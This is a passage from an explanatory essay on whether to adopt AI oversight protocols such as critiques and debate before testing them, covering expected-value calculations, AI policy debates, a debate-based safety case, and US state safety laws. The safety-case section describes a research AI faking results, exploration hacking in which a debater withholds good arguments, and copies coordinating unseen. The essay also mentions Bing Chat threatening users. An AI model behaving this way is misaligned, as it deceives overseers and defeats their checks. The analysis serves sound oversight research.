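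So the advantage of starting early is at most 1.6, while the cost of never testing is more than 20. If early use has a probability $b$ of preventing the test, its expected value is

$$(1-b) \times 37.6 + b \times 16 = 37.6 - 21.6b$$

This falls below 36 when $b$ is more than about 7%. A company that sees at least a 10% chance that managers will cancel the trial once everyone has the critique should wait, or make the trial harder to cancel.

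The comparison changes if the test might never happen. If the company would leave the protocol unused until someone tested it, waiting is better than using it permanently without a test only if the test has at least a 44% chance of happening. Supporters of early use often have in mind organisations where the chance is lower, and they may be right about those organisations.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the table includes a noisy test that approves 80% of helpful protocols, 10% of useless ones and 5% of harmful ones. It also shows the results if a harmful protocol loses 30 a month instead of 10. All the figures cover ten months and leave out the resources needed to run the test.

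| | Use it and never test | Wait for the test | Use it during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, harm of 10 | 16 | 36 | 37.6 |
| Noisy test, harm of 10 | 16 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Perfect test, harm of 30 | −24 | 36 | 33.6 |
| Noisy test, harm of 30 | −24 | 25.7 | 23.3 |

The noisy test is worth less but still clearly worth having. Even a test that gave the right answer only about two times in three, whatever the protocol's true effect, would be slightly better than no test. A larger harm would affect the timing more than a noisier test does. If a harmful protocol would lose more than 18 a month, using it untested has a negative expected value even for one month, and the company should wait.

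Frequent model changes strengthen the case for early use. If the company gets a new model every two months and each change makes the earlier result worthless, it needs five tests in ten months. Waiting for each result before using the protocol is worth 20 in total, only 4 more than using it without ever testing, so never testing would be better if each test cost more than 0.8, or $800. Using the protocol during the tests is worth 28, so the company could spend more on each test and still do better than if it never tested. A company in this position may benefit more from a quick check after every update than from one excellent trial.

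All of this depends on the three starting probabilities, which nobody can measure for a new protocol. The values used here are plausible given how critiques, lists and debates have done so far. Someone who gives a protocol a 70% chance of helping and a 5% chance of harm will find a much stronger case for early use. That person should write the probabilities down, since protocol designers have often been too optimistic.

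### How much evidence to demand

Governments face a related choice when they decide whether to regulate AI before its risks are well understood. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that asking for too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

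Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers.

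Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They found the article's proposed milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Bommasani and a larger group developed the case for evidence-based policy in July 2025, this time listing company ties for several authors. They acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They also warn that acting early may lead to useless measures, while waiting may leave people unprotected. They propose that policy speed up the production of evidence through testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.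 They recommend agreeing in advance on which findings would lead to which policies, so that people who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on how to respond to it.

The two groups therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want governments to require disclosure now. They differ mainly over how suspicious to be of calls for more evidence and how much proof to require before adopting a stricter rule.

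Neither position settles whether to adopt an oversight protocol, because the dispute is mostly about evidence that a risk exists, while a company choosing a protocol needs evidence that the protocol works. Someone can be certain that AI systems will make dangerous mistakes without knowing whether debate helps people catch them.

A rule requiring a critique before every approval would count as process regulation under Casper and colleagues' definition. But they favour process rules because these produce information with little burden, and a compulsory critique could do the opposite by taking up reviewers' time and, if it applied to everyone, removing the comparison group. Their argument much better supports a rule that developers must publish how well judges did with and without any protocol the developers rely on. Bommasani's group could probably accept that rule too.

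### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Writing one requires listing everything that must be true for a protocol to work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) did this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one, Geoffrey Irving, had helped propose debate in 2018.

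The danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. In their hypothetical setup, the system works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the system through debate before it starts work and continue the training while it works, and they put the final paper through several more debates before using it.

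The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays the game this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training stops the error rate from rising above a set limit during use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't do unacceptable harm.

Experiments can support some of the premises behind these claims, but others need a proof or method that did not exist when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

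| Premise | What could support it | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Testable, but results from mathematics may not apply elsewhere |
| More training no longer improves the debaters much | Measurements during training | Observable |
| The debaters are not deliberately avoiding strong arguments | A way to estimate the rewards of strategies they have not tried | No reliable method |
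| A debater can't win with a flawed argument too complex for anyone to refute | A mathematical proof | Depended on a new form of debate, not yet published |
| Small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer | Unknown | Evidence left blank |
| The remaining errors can't add up to sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Depends on keeping each run separate |

The experiments on debate bear mostly on the premise about human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many rounds of training, so they worry only about errors that consistently favour one kind of argument, which a judge's accuracy alone doesn't reveal. By that standard, Carro and colleagues' finding that people were right only about 59% of the time after a debate is less worrying than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that a change in presentation moved judges by 8.6 percentage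 points, which is more worrying because a system in training could learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how low this systematic error has to be.

No trial with human judges could establish the premise that debaters aren't avoiding certain arguments. In exploration hacking, a model in training avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning of them. Judges would see an ordinary debate and could judge everything in it correctly. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed, but they call the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

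A low average error rate may not be enough to satisfy the final premise. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run then has ten bad actions. If each action goes wrong independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But a system that took no bad actions in two runs out of three and 30 in the third would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does the worst harm it can, and they reset the datacentre so that runs can't build on each other. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating. Someone using their argument would therefore need evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

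Even if every premise held, the argument would cover only settings where a few mistakes do little damage. Where one mistake could be disastrous, continued training comes too late to prevent it, and Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for these settings. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". This is more useful than a general statement that debate is promising, because a developer can see which gaps a trial would fill.

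*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for AI alignment. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have tended to use it to justify a system that already exists. This criticism is reasonable and also applies to oversight protocols. A company that lists its assumptions before adopting a critique protocol can design the rollout to test them against a comparison group, which may no longer exist if the company waits until an auditor asks.

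### What developers say they do

Several large developers have announced some form of critique or automated review, but the announcements by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic don't compare users' verdicts with and without a protocol in everyday work. Microsoft's accuracy figure for Researcher measures only the accuracy of the reports, and Anthropic's test provides little evidence about how to help the people who still approve commands themselves. When OpenAI introduced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was starting to give similar critics to the people who rate its models' answers, although its researchers' direct test of people's verdicts had found no significant benefit.

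Debate is mainly a research method so far, and checklists are more common in training and automatic grading than as an aid to people.

Buhl and colleagues report that by May 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These documents would be a natural place to publish tests of oversight protocols.

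### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to have safety procedures and follow them. None of the laws sets a standard for how well the procedures must work, and their provisions on safety frameworks don't mention debate, critiques or checklists.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including reviewing whether its safeguards are adequate, using third parties to assess their effectiveness, and managing the risk that a model gets around oversight. The provision doesn't specify a test of effectiveness or a minimum result.

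The law is also narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The duty to publish a framework applies only to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power. A company that only uses an AI system to write code has no duties under that provision, and neither does the office manager's firm.

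New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate lists the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

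Suppose a developer's framework requires a second model to critique every risk assessment before a person approves it. The developer breaks the framework if it skips the critiques, but not if it provides them all and they make people's verdicts worse. The penalty for breaking a framework might even discourage developers from promising a specific test, because a vague framework is harder to break.

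Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could violate this prohibition by claiming that its critiques improved verdicts when its own trial had shown the opposite. But the prohibition doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer that had never tested its critiques might well argue that its claims about them met that standard.

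Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer must publish the report with suitable redactions.

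The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". That improves on self-reporting, but a critique step can operate as intended without improving any verdicts. An auditor could ask for evidence of accuracy when assessing internal controls, but the audit provision doesn't require it unless the developer's own framework promised such a test.

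These laws at least let developers drop a protocol that fails. Developers in all three states must review their frameworks every year, and they can make a major change if they publish it with a justification within 30 days. A developer could set every oversight protocol it hasn't yet tested to expire at the annual review.

### Conditions for provisional use

Early use is defensible when it is likely to lead to a test, the possible harm is limited and stopping is easy. A company can meet these conditions by agreeing on five things before it switches the protocol on.

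The company should write down whose verdicts the protocol will improve, on what work and by how much. For the code-review critique, the claim is that the share of correct verdicts will rise by at least five percentage points.

A random half of the engineers should continue without critiques as a comparison group. In the example with numbers, this costs the company $800 in the month of the test, and the company could learn something worth more than $20,000. If keeping the same engineers in that group would be unfair or hurt morale, they can all take turns, as long as a computer randomizes the order.

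The critique should switch off automatically after six months, or sooner if the coding model or the critic changes. Renewing it should require a result, not a manager's general impression that it is going well.

**The other safeguards should stay as they were**, including the second reviewer, the automatic tests and the limits on what the AI system can access. A critique that finds no problems should not lead anyone to approve a change they would otherwise have held back. The company should also avoid telling customers that the critique makes its software safer, because a public promise would make the critique harder to remove.

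The company should stop using the critique if the trial rules out a five-point gain, and stop immediately if the critique is clearly making verdicts worse. It should also decide in advance what to do if the trial is inconclusive. Switching the critique off is the better default if it takes a lot of time. If it takes very little, the company might keep it for another six months and run a new trial.

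Even under these conditions, some uses are too dangerous to allow a month of untested use, which may be the case when a bad verdict could expose customers' medical records. The company can still collect evidence by having reviewers give a binding verdict first, then showing them the critique and asking what they would have decided. The critique can't cause harm through the binding verdicts as long as reviewers work as carefully as before. The company should check that they do by comparing them with reviewers who are left out of the trial.

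The office manager can't run a trial, because if she checks 20 AI answers a month, she would need about ten years to collect the 2,500 independent judgments required to test for a five-point gain. She can realistically only use the protocol without testing it herself or not use it, so she should look for a trial by the supplier or by someone with similar work. If there isn't one, a cheap critique may still be worth trying on small contracts, with a lawyer continuing to check the large ones and a few randomly chosen small ones. If the lawyer finds a serious error in an answer that the critique had led her to accept, she would have good enough reason to stop using the critique. One error wouldn't prove it useless, but she has no stronger evidence in its favour.
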